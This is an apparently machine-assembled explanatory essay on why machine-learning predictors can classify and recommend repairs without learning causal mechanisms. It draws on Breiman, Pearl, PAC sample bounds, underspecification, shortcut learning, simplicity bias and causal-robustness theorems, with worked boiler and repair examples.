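# Why machine learning models can classify and repair without understanding the underlying mechanism

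## What it means to predict well without knowing the mechanism

In machine learning, a program learns the rule for a task from examples, whereas in older programs a person wrote the rule. Such programs now identify diseases from scans, sort faults in machinery and propose repairs to software. Many of them learned from pairs of inputs and correct answers, without being given an explanation of how a lung, a gearbox or a payroll program works. Good results on these tasks therefore do not show whether a program has learned such an explanation or manages without one. The difference matters in practice because a rule that only matches past cases can fail when the cases change, and its past results do not reveal this weakness. Statisticians were arguing about this well before the current generation of AI, and philosophers have recently taken it up for language models.

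### Fitting a rule and testing it

A predictor is a rule, learned from examples, that maps an input (an X-ray, a bug report) to an output (a label, a fix). *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes one that the statistician Leo Breiman helped build for the US Environmental Protection Agency to detect whether a compound contained chlorine. The agency had the compound's mass spectrum, a chart of the weights of the fragments into which the molecule breaks, but a trained chemist needed a long time to work out the structure from it. Breiman had spectra for 30,000 compounds of known structure. He set aside 5,000 at random and used the other 25,000 to grow a decision tree, a branching series of yes–no questions. The questions came from a set of 1,500 written with the known hallmarks of chlorine in mind. The tree was 95% accurate both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

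Testing on cases kept aside guards against overfitting, in which a rule with enough adjustable parts reproduces its training cases almost perfectly, including their accidental features, but does badly on new ones. The goal is a low generalization error, E[L(Y, φ(X))], where φ is the predictor, X an input, Y the true answer, L the penalty (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one), and E the average over new cases from the training distribution. The training distribution is the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. The 95% figure applies to compounds like those in the database and may not hold for others.

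Most current systems first go through pretraining, which is training on a large general dataset before the few examples of the task at hand. A language model is pretrained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. After "The best pet is a", for example, it should give "dog" a higher probability than "carburettor". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how this simple task rewards a model for forming general-purpose internal distinctions. One of its examples is a feature inside a model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages, paraphrases and pictures. A later task with few examples can draw on such features.

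Pretraining also makes the test harder to interpret. If the training data included much of the web, it is hard to be sure that a held-out case is new. The data will also include written explanations of mechanisms, such as those in boiler manuals and pathology textbooks, but their presence does not show whether the model's answers depend on them.

### A repair table and a boiler

Suppose a heating engineer uses twenty years of call-outs to compile a table that matches each symptom to the part whose replacement fixed it. When the radiators are hot but the taps are cold, the table lists the diverter valve; when the burner lights and goes out within seconds, the flame sensor; and when the pressure drops every few days, the expansion vessel. An apprentice who has never opened a boiler can use the table to predict which part to replace and be right most of the time.

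An account of the mechanism, by contrast, explains how the boiler works. A burner heats water, and a pump moves it through the radiators. When someone opens a hot tap, the diverter valve sends the heated water to a second circuit that warms the tap supply. Water expands as it heats, and the expansion vessel, a small tank with a cushion of air, absorbs the extra volume. If the pressure falls too low, a switch stops the burner from lighting.

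This second thing describes a mechanism, the causal process that produces the data (here, the symptoms) and determines what would happen if someone changed part of the system. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) follows philosophers of science in dividing a mechanism into entities, such as the boiler's valves and water, and activities, such as heating and pumping. It also stresses that knowledge of a mechanism can be reused, as when the same few facts about the pump help answer many different questions.

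The state of a system is the set of facts about it that are enough to determine what it does next. For the boiler, these include the temperature, the pressure, the position of the valve, the condition of the parts, and the current demand for heat and hot water. Two boilers that match in all such facts are in the same state even if their histories differ, as when one owner let water out of a radiator yesterday and the other did so last week.

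A world model is an internal representation of a system's states and how they change. The engineer has one if she can mentally simulate how the boiler behaves. Usage varies, as *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) acknowledges. Some researchers apply the term to anything that predicts the next state. That paper also requires a grasp of why the next state follows, just as Newton's laws explain the orbits that Kepler had only fitted with curves.

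Intervening in a system means changing it from outside rather than just observing it. A low reading on the boiler's dial is a good sign that the burner will not light, but bending the needle upwards will not light it. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, writes P(y | x) for the probability of y when one sees x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability when one sets x. Above both he places a third level, for questions about what would have happened if someone had acted otherwise ("Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?").

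An invented case shows how far seeing and doing can come apart. Say that 8% of homes with a smart thermostat have a breakdown in winter, against 17% of homes without one. Say also that owners who buy the thermostat tend to have the boiler serviced: 80% of them do, and 20% of the others. Serviced boilers fail 5% of the time and unserviced ones 20%, whatever the thermostat. Half of all homes have the thermostat, so half of all boilers get a service. Pearl's formula for a third factor z that affects both x and y is

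P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z),

which here gives 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%, with the thermostat or without it. Fitting one in every home would prevent no breakdowns at all. A predictor that used thermostats to forecast breakdowns would still be accurate, as long as nobody acted on it. The formula is valid only if servicing is the sole common influence, and Pearl points out that in a case like this the data can neither confirm nor refute that assumption.

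The engineer's table does not fit neatly into this scheme, because a repair is an intervention and the right-hand column records how past repairs turned out. The table therefore contains information about the effects of interventions, but only ones she has already tried, on the sort of boiler she usually works on. Pearl's complaint about learning machines concerned interventions "not encountered before". Much repair work repeats interventions that somebody has already tried, and for those a record of what worked can be enough.

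The last term is transfer, which means using what was learned in one task or setting to do better in another. Someone who knows how the boiler works can reason out whether the radiators will warm more slowly with the pump at half speed, but the table has no row for that case.

### Four tests

Whether any of this amounts to "understanding" depends on the word's definition, which is disputed. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "deeply divided" over whether language models understand, and the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a machine can have understanding on one account and lack it on another. When a person explains something well, we usually take it as evidence that they grasp the causes, but *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) leaves open whether a language model's fluent explanation is evidence of anything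 similar. Four narrower tests can be run in practice.

1. Correct answers after an intervention. Change part of the system, preferably in a way the training data did not cover, and compare the model's answer with what happens.
2. Transfer to new questions about the same system. Ask something that the training task never posed, or give the model a handful of examples of a new task and look at how it extends them.
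3. The same treatment for inputs in the same state. Find two descriptions that differ in wording or history but leave the system in the same condition, and check that the answers agree.
4. Reliance on evidence that bears on the answer. Alter the relevant part of the input and the answer should move; alter an irrelevant part, such as the letterhead on the fault report, and it should stay put. A model that fails here is using a shortcut, a cue that happened to go with the right answer in the training data.

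A system can pass some of these and fail others. The engineer's table passes the first only for the replacements it lists, and it fails the second. Its result on the third depends on how customers describe the fault. If "no heating since I bled the radiators" and "no heating since I painted behind the radiator" have separate rows with different parts, two boilers that both need only a top-up of water will get different repairs. The table does well on the fourth, since hot radiators and cold taps do bear on the diverter valve. Trained networks can have mixed results too. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model that forecast planetary orbits accurately, but its predictions of the forces involved amounted to a nonsensical law of gravity.

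A person can also understand a mechanism and predict badly. An apprentice fresh from college may be able to explain exactly how the boiler works and still order the wrong part, because he doesn't know which parts usually wear out first.

### Two views of what a model is for

Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into responses, and described two cultures of modelling it. Data modellers, by his estimate 98% of statisticians, assume a particular random process inside the box and estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts the responses well. Breiman thought the data modellers had their priorities wrong, because their conclusions are about the model's mechanism, which may be a poor copy of nature's. He judged a model by how closely its outputs matched nature's for the same inputs, measured by accuracy on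 a test set.

Breiman concluded that higher predictive accuracy goes with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. One of his examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 123 survived, so predicting that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard data model, reduced the error to 17.4%, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reduced it to 12.3%. The two methods also differed in which variables ranked as important. The forest's were variables 12 and 17, and either one alone predicted almost as well as the full set, with an error of 14.3%.

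That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the two variables turned out to be nearly interchangeable as predictors, and the forest provides no way to tell whether changing either would save a patient or whether both only reflect an underlying cause. Breiman's own paper raises a further problem, which he named the Rashomon effect after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories. He fitted a small neural network to the same data 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions, each with about the same test error but a different picture of the data. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that any one of those pictures is right.

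In a comment printed with the paper, David Cox accepted, somewhat reluctantly by his own account, that a black box may be the better choice when new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in short-term flood forecasting. But he said that much prediction is for quite different conditions, such as how cutting the medical use of X-rays by a tenth would affect cancer rates. Cox thought that predictions about such interventions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the process.

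Shmueli (2010) argues in *To Explain or to Predict?* that explaining and predicting are separate aims that call for different choices at every step, from collecting data to judging the result. Explanatory modelling is used to test causal hypotheses that come from a theory, while predictive modelling is used to find associations that will hold in new observations, and its function can be built from the data alone. The choice of variables also differs. For example, the barrel a wine is aged in helps explain its quality, but can't be used to forecast that quality while the grapes are still on the vine.

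Her most surprising point is that a false model can predict better than the true one. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the scatter that no model removes. Bias comes from using the wrong form of model, and variance comes from estimating the model on a limited sample. Suppose the noise is 4. The true model has no bias, but it has many quantities to estimate, so its variance is 3 and its total error is 7. A cruder model that leaves out a real but minor cause has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, so its total error is only 6. With ten times the data, the variances shrink to about 0.3 and 0.1, and the true model has the lower error, 4.3 against 5.1. Someone who wants the best forecast from a small sample may therefore be right to leave out a known cause. Predictive power and explanatory power therefore need separate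 assessment, and Shmueli calls it a common misconception that predictive power can be inferred from explanatory power. She does not rank explanation above prediction, though. If a theory forecasts far worse than a black box on the same data, it is evidently missing something that could still be found.

Pearl's position is stricter. He holds that no amount of purely observational data can answer a question about intervention without causal assumptions from elsewhere. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Pearl (2020) reread the 2001 paper and concluded that both cultures were describing data and neither was modelling causes. But he moved towards Breiman on one point, calling his case for algorithmic prediction justified because once a causal model determines what to estimate, an uninterpretable algorithm can estimate it. Working statisticians have also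 moved towards Breiman. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, find that the two camps have become harder to tell apart, largely because data modellers took up algorithmic methods.

### An account made for language models

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) starts with a doctor who has given a language model a puzzling case and must decide whether to believe its diagnosis. A benchmark score of 95% is not enough to decide, because a model can reach that score with shortcuts. The model's record on similar cases would help more, but which cases count as similar depends on the causes of this patient's disease, which she is still trying to find out. So she needs to know something about how the model arrived at its answer. She might ask whether the answer tracks what an intervention would change, whether it survives variation, and whether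 it fits with what the model says about the course and treatment of the disease. Philosophers have proposed these properties, which are similar to the four tests, as marks of understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann infer that the concept of understanding is unavoidable. Anyone who insists that the model only matches patterns must still separate the patterns that follow the structure of the disease from those that do not, and in their view this brings the concept back under another name. The argument shows that the doctor needs this distinction, but it is less clear that she needs the word "understanding", since a sceptic could run the four tests without using it.

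They propose that a model understands a matter to the extent that it contains "sound circuitry" and this circuitry reliably controls its output. Sound circuitry consists of internal states that correspond, not by accident, to the things and dependencies that matter for the task, together with computation that uses this correspondence. They add the condition about control because, on the evidence they review, language models are bundles of parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. A person's ability to explain a disease is a fair sign that they can also diagnose it and predict what a treatment will do. In a language model, different mechanisms may produce the explanation and the diagnosis, so success at one is a poor guide to success at the other.

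Queloz and Beckmann discuss a case from research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt described a woman thirty weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances", which a doctor would ask about if she suspected preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The researchers traced the answer through an internal feature for preeclampsia, a word that did not appear in the prompt. When they suppressed the feature, the leading answer changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis of a bile disorder. The trace covers a single prompt, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that it supports trust only in that type of diagnosis for that type of case.

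## Why a few examples can be enough

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how many examples a learner needs. Its results hold for whole families of rules and any source of data, whereas the preeclampsia trace covered one answer from one model. These results explain why a predictor can be accurate on familiar kinds of cases without any correct account of what produced those cases.

### A guarantee that leaves out the mechanism

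Suppose a heating firm wants a rule that uses a customer's report to decide whether the van should carry a new pump. The report form has ten boxes. Each candidate rule picks some of the boxes and says to bring a pump if the customer ticked any of them. Each box is either in a rule or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates. Assume that one of these rules is right for every job. The learner checks the rules against past jobs, removes every rule that got a job wrong, and picks any one of those left.

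Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, gives a short proof of how many past jobs are enough, a result that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. Call a rule bad if its error rate on new cases is above ε. A bad rule gets a randomly drawn job right with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives m independent jobs with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If H is the set of candidates and |H| their number, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Keeping that chance below a tolerated risk δ requires

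m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and the formula gives (6.93 + 3.00)/0.05, or 199 jobs. A form with twenty boxes allows about a million rules, and 338 jobs are enough. The formula uses the logarithm of the number of rules, so doubling that number adds only about 14 jobs.

The formula doesn't refer to pumps or water. The proof's only assumption about the world is that past and future jobs come independently from the same distribution, which can be any distribution. Sutherland (2025) calls this a striking property of such bounds in the course notes *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*. Because the result holds equally for boilers and loan applications, it cannot contain information about how either works.

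The guarantee also applies whether a rule relies on a cause or a coincidence. Suppose one of the boxes is "reported through the Leeds office", and Leeds happens to have all the customers with worn pumps. The rule that uses this box is perfect, and the guarantee covers it as fully as a rule based on cold radiators. The guarantee no longer applies when the firm takes on customers in another city, because their reports come from a different distribution.

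### Twelve faults and three remedies

The pump rule had only two possible outputs, yes and no. More generally, choosing an action requires only the distinctions that change which action is best. Suppose a packaging machine can fail in twelve ways, each with a recognisable pattern of symptoms. The technician has three remedies: clean the sensors, replace the drive unit or reload the control software. Each remedy cures a different four of the faults. A learner trained on records of symptoms and the remedy that worked can sort the twelve patterns into three groups and repair every machine. Its output narrows the fault only to four candidates, so if all the faults are equally common, a guess at which one occurred is right a quarter of the time.

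The coarser task also needs fewer examples. There are 3¹² = 531,441 ways to assign a remedy to each pattern, but 12¹², or nearly nine trillion, ways to assign a fault. By the formula above, 324 examples are enough to learn the remedies and 657 to learn the faults. Someone would also have to open each broken machine to identify its fault, whereas the repair log already records which remedy worked.

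Training on remedies never penalises the learner for merging two faults that have the same cure. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello, which tended to lump together boards that allow the same legal moves. Merging faults is harmless as long as the remedies don't change. But if the manufacturer redesigns the drive unit and the new one cures only three of the four faults the old one did, the three groups can't be used to identify the machines with the fourth.

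### Why every learner needs a bias

The sample formula assumes that something has already limited the set of candidate rules. Suppose there are a hundred possible fault reports, all equally common, and each calls for one of two repairs. If the learner has no reason to expect similar reports to need similar repairs, all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of assigning repairs are candidates. After 50 examples, at least 50 reports remain unseen. Any learner gets half of those wrong on average over all the assignments, so its average error across all the reports is at least 25%. The formula calls for 1,447 examples in this case, far more than the hundred different reports that exist.

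The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this by showing that every learning algorithm fails on some distribution. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) contains a computer-checked proof for tasks with two possible answers. A learner that succeeds must therefore have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same examples.

The ten-box form is a hard bias because it excludes every rule it cannot express. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends soft biases, which exclude no rules but favor some over others. In one example, Wilson took a 15th-degree polynomial, which is flexible enough to overfit badly, and added a penalty that grows with the power of each term, so that the curve bends only when a straight line doesn't fit the data. On three problems and over a range of data sizes, the penalized polynomial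 did as well as or better than both a 2nd-degree polynomial and the same 15th-degree polynomial without the penalty.

The theory can accommodate soft preferences. Give each rule h a weight P(h), fixed before the examples arrive, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, after n examples,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

This version doesn't assume that any rule is perfect, so it requires more examples. For a rule with weight 1/1,024, guaranteeing that the true error is within five percentage points of the training error takes 1,986 examples, compared with 199 under the earlier formula. A natural choice is to give more weight to rules with shorter descriptions. The guarantee then depends more on the compressed size of the trained model than on its number of parameters. Wilson points to informative bounds of this kind for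 models with billions of parameters. "True error" still means error on the training distribution.

Whether a preference for short descriptions helps depends on the problems people actually have. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that it does help, because datasets with no description much shorter than the data themselves hardly ever come up in practice, even though they make up nearly all conceivable datasets. This empirical claim is plausible given how many different tasks the same networks can learn. It supports the expectation that some short rule will predict well, but a very short rule, such as "reported through the Leeds office", need not describe the mechanism.

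D'Amour, Heller and colleagues note in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that a pretrained language model sometimes gets only a few hundred labelled examples of its task. In terms of the bound, pretraining changes the weights on the rules before the labelled examples arrive. If it raises the weight of a perfect rule from about one in a million to 1/1,024, the number of labelled examples needed falls from 338 to 199. The 199 covers only the last step of training and leaves out the text that raised the weight, which for the BERT language models in their study was Wikipedia and a large collection of books.

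### Many rules with the same score

The bounds apply to whichever rule the learner keeps, and it could usually have kept many others. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out cases. Breiman gave an early example when he got 32 distinct networks from one simple dataset. D'Amour and colleagues studied how such predictors behave away from the training distribution, where their scores can differ.

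The paper's simplest example is an epidemic simulated with a standard set of equations, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate only this difference, not β and D separately. Growth of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. The first pair of values gives a peak with 30% of the population infected, and the second gives a peak below 5%. In the paper's simulations, forecasts that fitted the observed data identically had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting value given to the fitting program.

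The example is awkward because the learner already had the right equations but lacked data that could determine the numbers in them. Epidemiologists deal with this by bringing in outside knowledge, such as how long patients shed the virus.

The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. On ordinary held-out pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Any two copies disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary pictures and on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.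 A larger network with much more pretraining was more accurate throughout, but the accuracy of its 30 versions still varied more on low-contrast pictures, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

Language models varied in what they relied on as well as in how well they did. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 models from five pretrainings of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. Every model's ratings correlated closely with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between how strongly each model linked professions with men or women and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on the gender stereotype far more than others that were about as accurate.

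Underspecification differs from the more familiar failure in which a shortcut raises the score on the training distribution. In that case, every training run should pick up the shortcut, and all the resulting models should fail in the same way. With underspecification, one of the tied predictors may also work elsewhere, but the held-out test can't identify it. Fixing a shortcut that raises the score requires changing the data, whereas an extra test or a better-chosen bias can break a tie with little or no loss of accuracy.

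### Why training often settles on a shortcut

If training chose at random among the rules that fit the examples equally well, shortcuts would turn up about as often as their share of those rules. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) presents evidence that they turn up often. It arranges decision rules in nested sets. Only some of the possible rules fit the training examples, only some of those do well on held-out cases from the same distribution, and fewer still keep working when the distribution changes. A rule built on a shortcut passes the held-out test but fails after the change. The paper's examples include image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass and an X-ray model that detected a hospital's own metal marker.

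They also trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore separate them perfectly by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. It learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. People would choose shape, but nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended rule.

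The network's design broke this tie. Each of its units was connected to every pixel, which made position easy to use. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole picture, could not have taken that shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues list three other sources of inductive bias: the training data, the method of adjusting the parameters, and the loss function, which scores errors during training. The most common loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works.

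*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested the preference directly by making several cues equally predictive. Its method, WCST-ML, is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a patient has to switch between rules for sorting cards. In the training pictures, an object's colour, size, shape and orientation always varied together, so each of the four predicted the label perfectly. In the test pictures, they no longer varied together. For example, if small red objects were class 1 in training and large blue objects were class 2, a model that put a small blue object in class 1 was using size rather than colour.

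All three network designs tested, with ten random starts each, relied on colour far more than any other cue. In two of the designs, accuracy was near 100% for colour and at chance for every other cue. When colour was removed as a cue, the networks relied mainly on size. On photographs of faces the preference was weaker, but all three designs relied on ethnicity more than gender or age, which is a practical worry for anyone who trains on such data.

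To explain why models prefer some cues to others, Scimeca and colleagues measured how large a network has to be to memorise the labels from each cue alone. Colour required about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. The models preferred the cues in the same order, with colour first. The proposed explanation is that simple functions occupy far more of the parameter space, so a network with randomly chosen parameters is exponentially more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. Training is therefore more likely to find a solution that uses colour. Researchers had earlier used this tendency, called simplicity bias, to explain why large networks generalise well instead of memorising noise.

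Four cues in toy pictures are weak evidence for a general law, and the number of parameters is only a rough measure of complexity, which cannot be computed exactly. An older experiment suggests that networks can use more abstract cues even though they prefer simpler ones. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), a network favoured the low-level cue when two cues were equally present, but began to use the more abstract one as well when the low-level cue was sometimes wrong.

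### How the amount of data changes the choice

That older result raises the question of how often a shortcut has to fail before a network gives it up. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer it by treating learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of pictures that they already have. You can send a rule first and then whatever corrections it needs. The total cost in bits, leaving out randomness that no rule can remove, is

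cost = L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the length of rule p, N the number of examples and D(p) the average correction per example. The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total.

In an invented example, three rules sort photographs of land birds and water birds. A rule based on the background takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of correction per picture. A rule based on the bird's body takes 600 bits and needs 0.1 bits of correction per picture. A third rule, which adds subtle clues about where each picture was taken, takes 3,000 bits and needs no correction.

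| Pictures | Background only | Bird's body | Body plus clues to location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | **350** | 650 | 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 2,600 | **1,100** | 3,000 |
| 50,000 | 25,100 | 5,600 | **3,000** |

The predictor uses the background with up to 1,250 training pictures, the body with 1,250 to 24,000, and the third rule beyond that. The third rule will fail on pictures from a new place, so training on more than 24,000 pictures makes the predictor less reliable there.

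Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell small numbers from large ones in images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape determined the label, its colour was an easy shortcut, and a watermark at the edge was a predictive cue that took a lot of memorising. They varied the reliability and complexity of the cues, calculated where the networks should switch between them, and trained networks on datasets of different sizes. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory predicts abrupt switches, but the networks shifted gradually because a real network can blend two cues. The theory also assumes that the competing rules use entirely separate features, which is rarely true outside a laboratory.

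Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2020 that shortcuts rarely go away when a dataset grows, but they had no formula for when they should. The compression account provides one. More data can displace a shortcut only if the shortcut makes mistakes that the better rule avoids. When the shortcut is perfect on the training distribution, as colour was for Scimeca and colleagues, both rules have the same D, so the shorter rule gives the shorter total description for every N, and more examples of the same sort don't change that. On this account, pretraining helps by shortening the descriptions of complicated rules before the task begins.

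Other recent work suggests that networks do not always rely on the simplest cue. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes how a strong shortcut can reduce its own influence. Training changes a network mostly in response to its remaining errors, so once the network correctly and confidently classifies the examples that fit the shortcut, the few that contradict the shortcut have more influence on further changes. The paper proposes that in capable models this can be enough to overcome the simplicity bias. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied the strength of the bias and found that different tasks did best with different amounts of it, as the no-free-lunch theorem would lead one to expect.

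Large models still use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures and found that even the best often relied on misleading associations. Further training on artificial examples helped with associations the models had not encountered before, but somewhat lowered their overall performance. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied models that learn by trial and reward when to use a tool. It added cues to the training questions that carried no information about whether a tool was needed, such as a tag that looks like an entry number from a web index. The cues varied in form and in the tool they suggested, to test which properties of a cue turn it into a shortcut.

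### What the theory cannot settle about one model

All of this shows that a model can do well without learning the mechanism, but any given model may still have learned it. The mechanism is sometimes the shortest adequate rule, especially when the examples are varied enough that every shortcut needs many corrections. In those cases, the compression account predicts that a network will learn the mechanism. Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain the result. That is a sensible burden of proof, and it leads to better tests, but it isn't evidence about what a particular network has learned.

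Researchers also can't work out in advance which rule will be simplest for a network. The length of a rule's shortest description is uncomputable, and the practical substitutes depend on the network. Marty and colleagues, for instance, estimate it from the number of examples a network needs to learn the rule, which requires training networks first. This is feasible in a laboratory task with three known cues, but nobody has a complete list of the cues in a medical scan or a bug report.

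The bounds are even less specific, because they use only a few facts about a model. Two of the 50 ResNets have the same design, the same training examples and almost the same score, so a bound calculated from those facts gives both the same guarantee. One may still be several points worse than the other on pixelated pictures, and we can only find out which one by testing both on such pictures.

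## When success requires a model of the mechanism

The sample bound covers new cases from the training distribution, and a model that relies on a shortcut can satisfy it as well as one that represents the mechanism. But a repair changes the machine. Other theoretical results concern what a learner must know to keep making good choices after such changes. They start from the fact that different mechanisms can produce exactly the same observations.

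### A warning light and a fault

Suppose a machine's warning light is on in half of inspections, a fault is present in half, and the two agree in 90%. Then 45% of inspections find both a lit light and a fault, 45% find neither, 5% find only the lit light, and 5% find only the fault. An inspector who sees the light on should put the chance of a fault at 90%, whatever causes the two to agree.

Suppose someone switches the light on by hand in every machine. If the light causes the fault, perhaps because the lamp overheats a relay behind it, 90% of the machines will have the fault. If the fault causes the light by triggering a sensor, the fault rate will stay at 50%. Removing all the bulbs would cut the fault rate to 10% in the first case and leave it at 50% in the second.

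Both mechanisms predict the same inspection records, as does a third in which low voltage causes both the light and the fault. A million more inspections would give more exact values for the 45% and the 5%, but wouldn't show which mechanism is right. A technician could settle the matter by taking the bulbs out of a few dozen machines, but the records contain no such intervention.

### Why more observations do not help

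In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that, for almost any system, complete information at one level of Pearl's causal hierarchy leaves questions at the next level open. The three levels are seeing, doing, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. For example, a different set of mechanisms could match everything anyone could observe and still respond differently to an intervention. Exceptions to this causal hierarchy theorem exist, but a system whose parameters were picked at random would have zero probability of being one. More data from the same level, or more computing power, would not answer the open questions.

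*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves that patient records alone cannot determine what would happen if everyone got a treatment that some patients did not receive. The records contain no information about how the treatment would have affected those patients, so one can assume any results for them without contradicting the records. Different assumed results lead to different predictions about treating everyone. The same argument applies to a series of actions.

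Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented drug. Of the patients who took it, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Yet if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease, and nearly all of them have high blood pressure, for which doctors prescribe the drug. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and none of the others, so the people who took it did well mainly because most of them were resistant. A predictor trained on these records would correctly forecast survival for patients on the drug but would be a terrible guide to whom to treat. A model trained on real hospital records made a similar mistake about pneumonia patients with asthma.

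The theorem rules out drawing conclusions about doing from observations alone. Observations combined with causal assumptions can still support such conclusions, as in the thermostat calculation. Data that include the results of interventions, such as a repair log or the published drug trials in a language model's training text, can also answer some questions about doing. By the same theorem, such data still leave open questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug.

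### Good decisions under every change

A decision-maker needs to know far less than the full effects of every intervention. The hierarchy theorem therefore leaves open whether good decisions after a change require a causal model or whether some other inductive bias would be enough. Richens and Everitt (2024) took up this question in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

In this setting, an agent sees some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a score, called its utility, that depends on the decision and the environment. Regret is how far the agent's average utility falls below the best achievable average. A regret bound δ guarantees that regret is at most δ under every change to the environment in a specified set.

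The proof needs several assumptions. The decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine the score, which is normally true of classification, since naming a disease does not change it. No single decision can be best in every environment. The agent must satisfy the regret bound under all "local interventions" and random mixtures of them. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, shifts it or flips it, regardless of the other variables. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain. Detecting the change itself would make the task harder, so the agent would still need everything it needs here. Whoever extracts the causal model must know the variables and the utility function.

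The extraction works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Imagine a program that decides whether to send a technician to a machine it cannot see. A visit costs £45 and an unattended fault costs £100, so the program should send someone when the chance of a fault is above 45%. An engineer tells it that in a share q of the machines somebody has switched the light on, and that in all the others somebody has removed the fault. If p is the probability of a fault after switching the light on, the chance of a fault in a random machine is q × p. The engineer raises q from zero and notes where the program starts sending technicians. At that point q × p = 0.45, so

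p = 0.45 / q.

If the program switches at q = 50%, the probability p is 90%. If it switches at q = 90%, p is 50%. A similar procedure with the light held off gives a second probability, either 10% or 50%. If the two probabilities differ, the light affects the fault.

Richens and Everitt proved that for almost all decision tasks, one can recover the complete causal graph by asking an optimal agent questions of this sort. The recovered model includes every arrow from cause to effect, together with the probabilities, for all variables that affect the utility, even those the agent never observes. In the dispatch example, the procedure couldn't reveal that the fault causes the light, because the light is only an effect and doesn't change the costs. If the program could see the light before deciding, the light would affect the costs through the decision, and the theorem would cover it. The converse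 also holds, since anyone with the causal model can work out the best decision after any such change.

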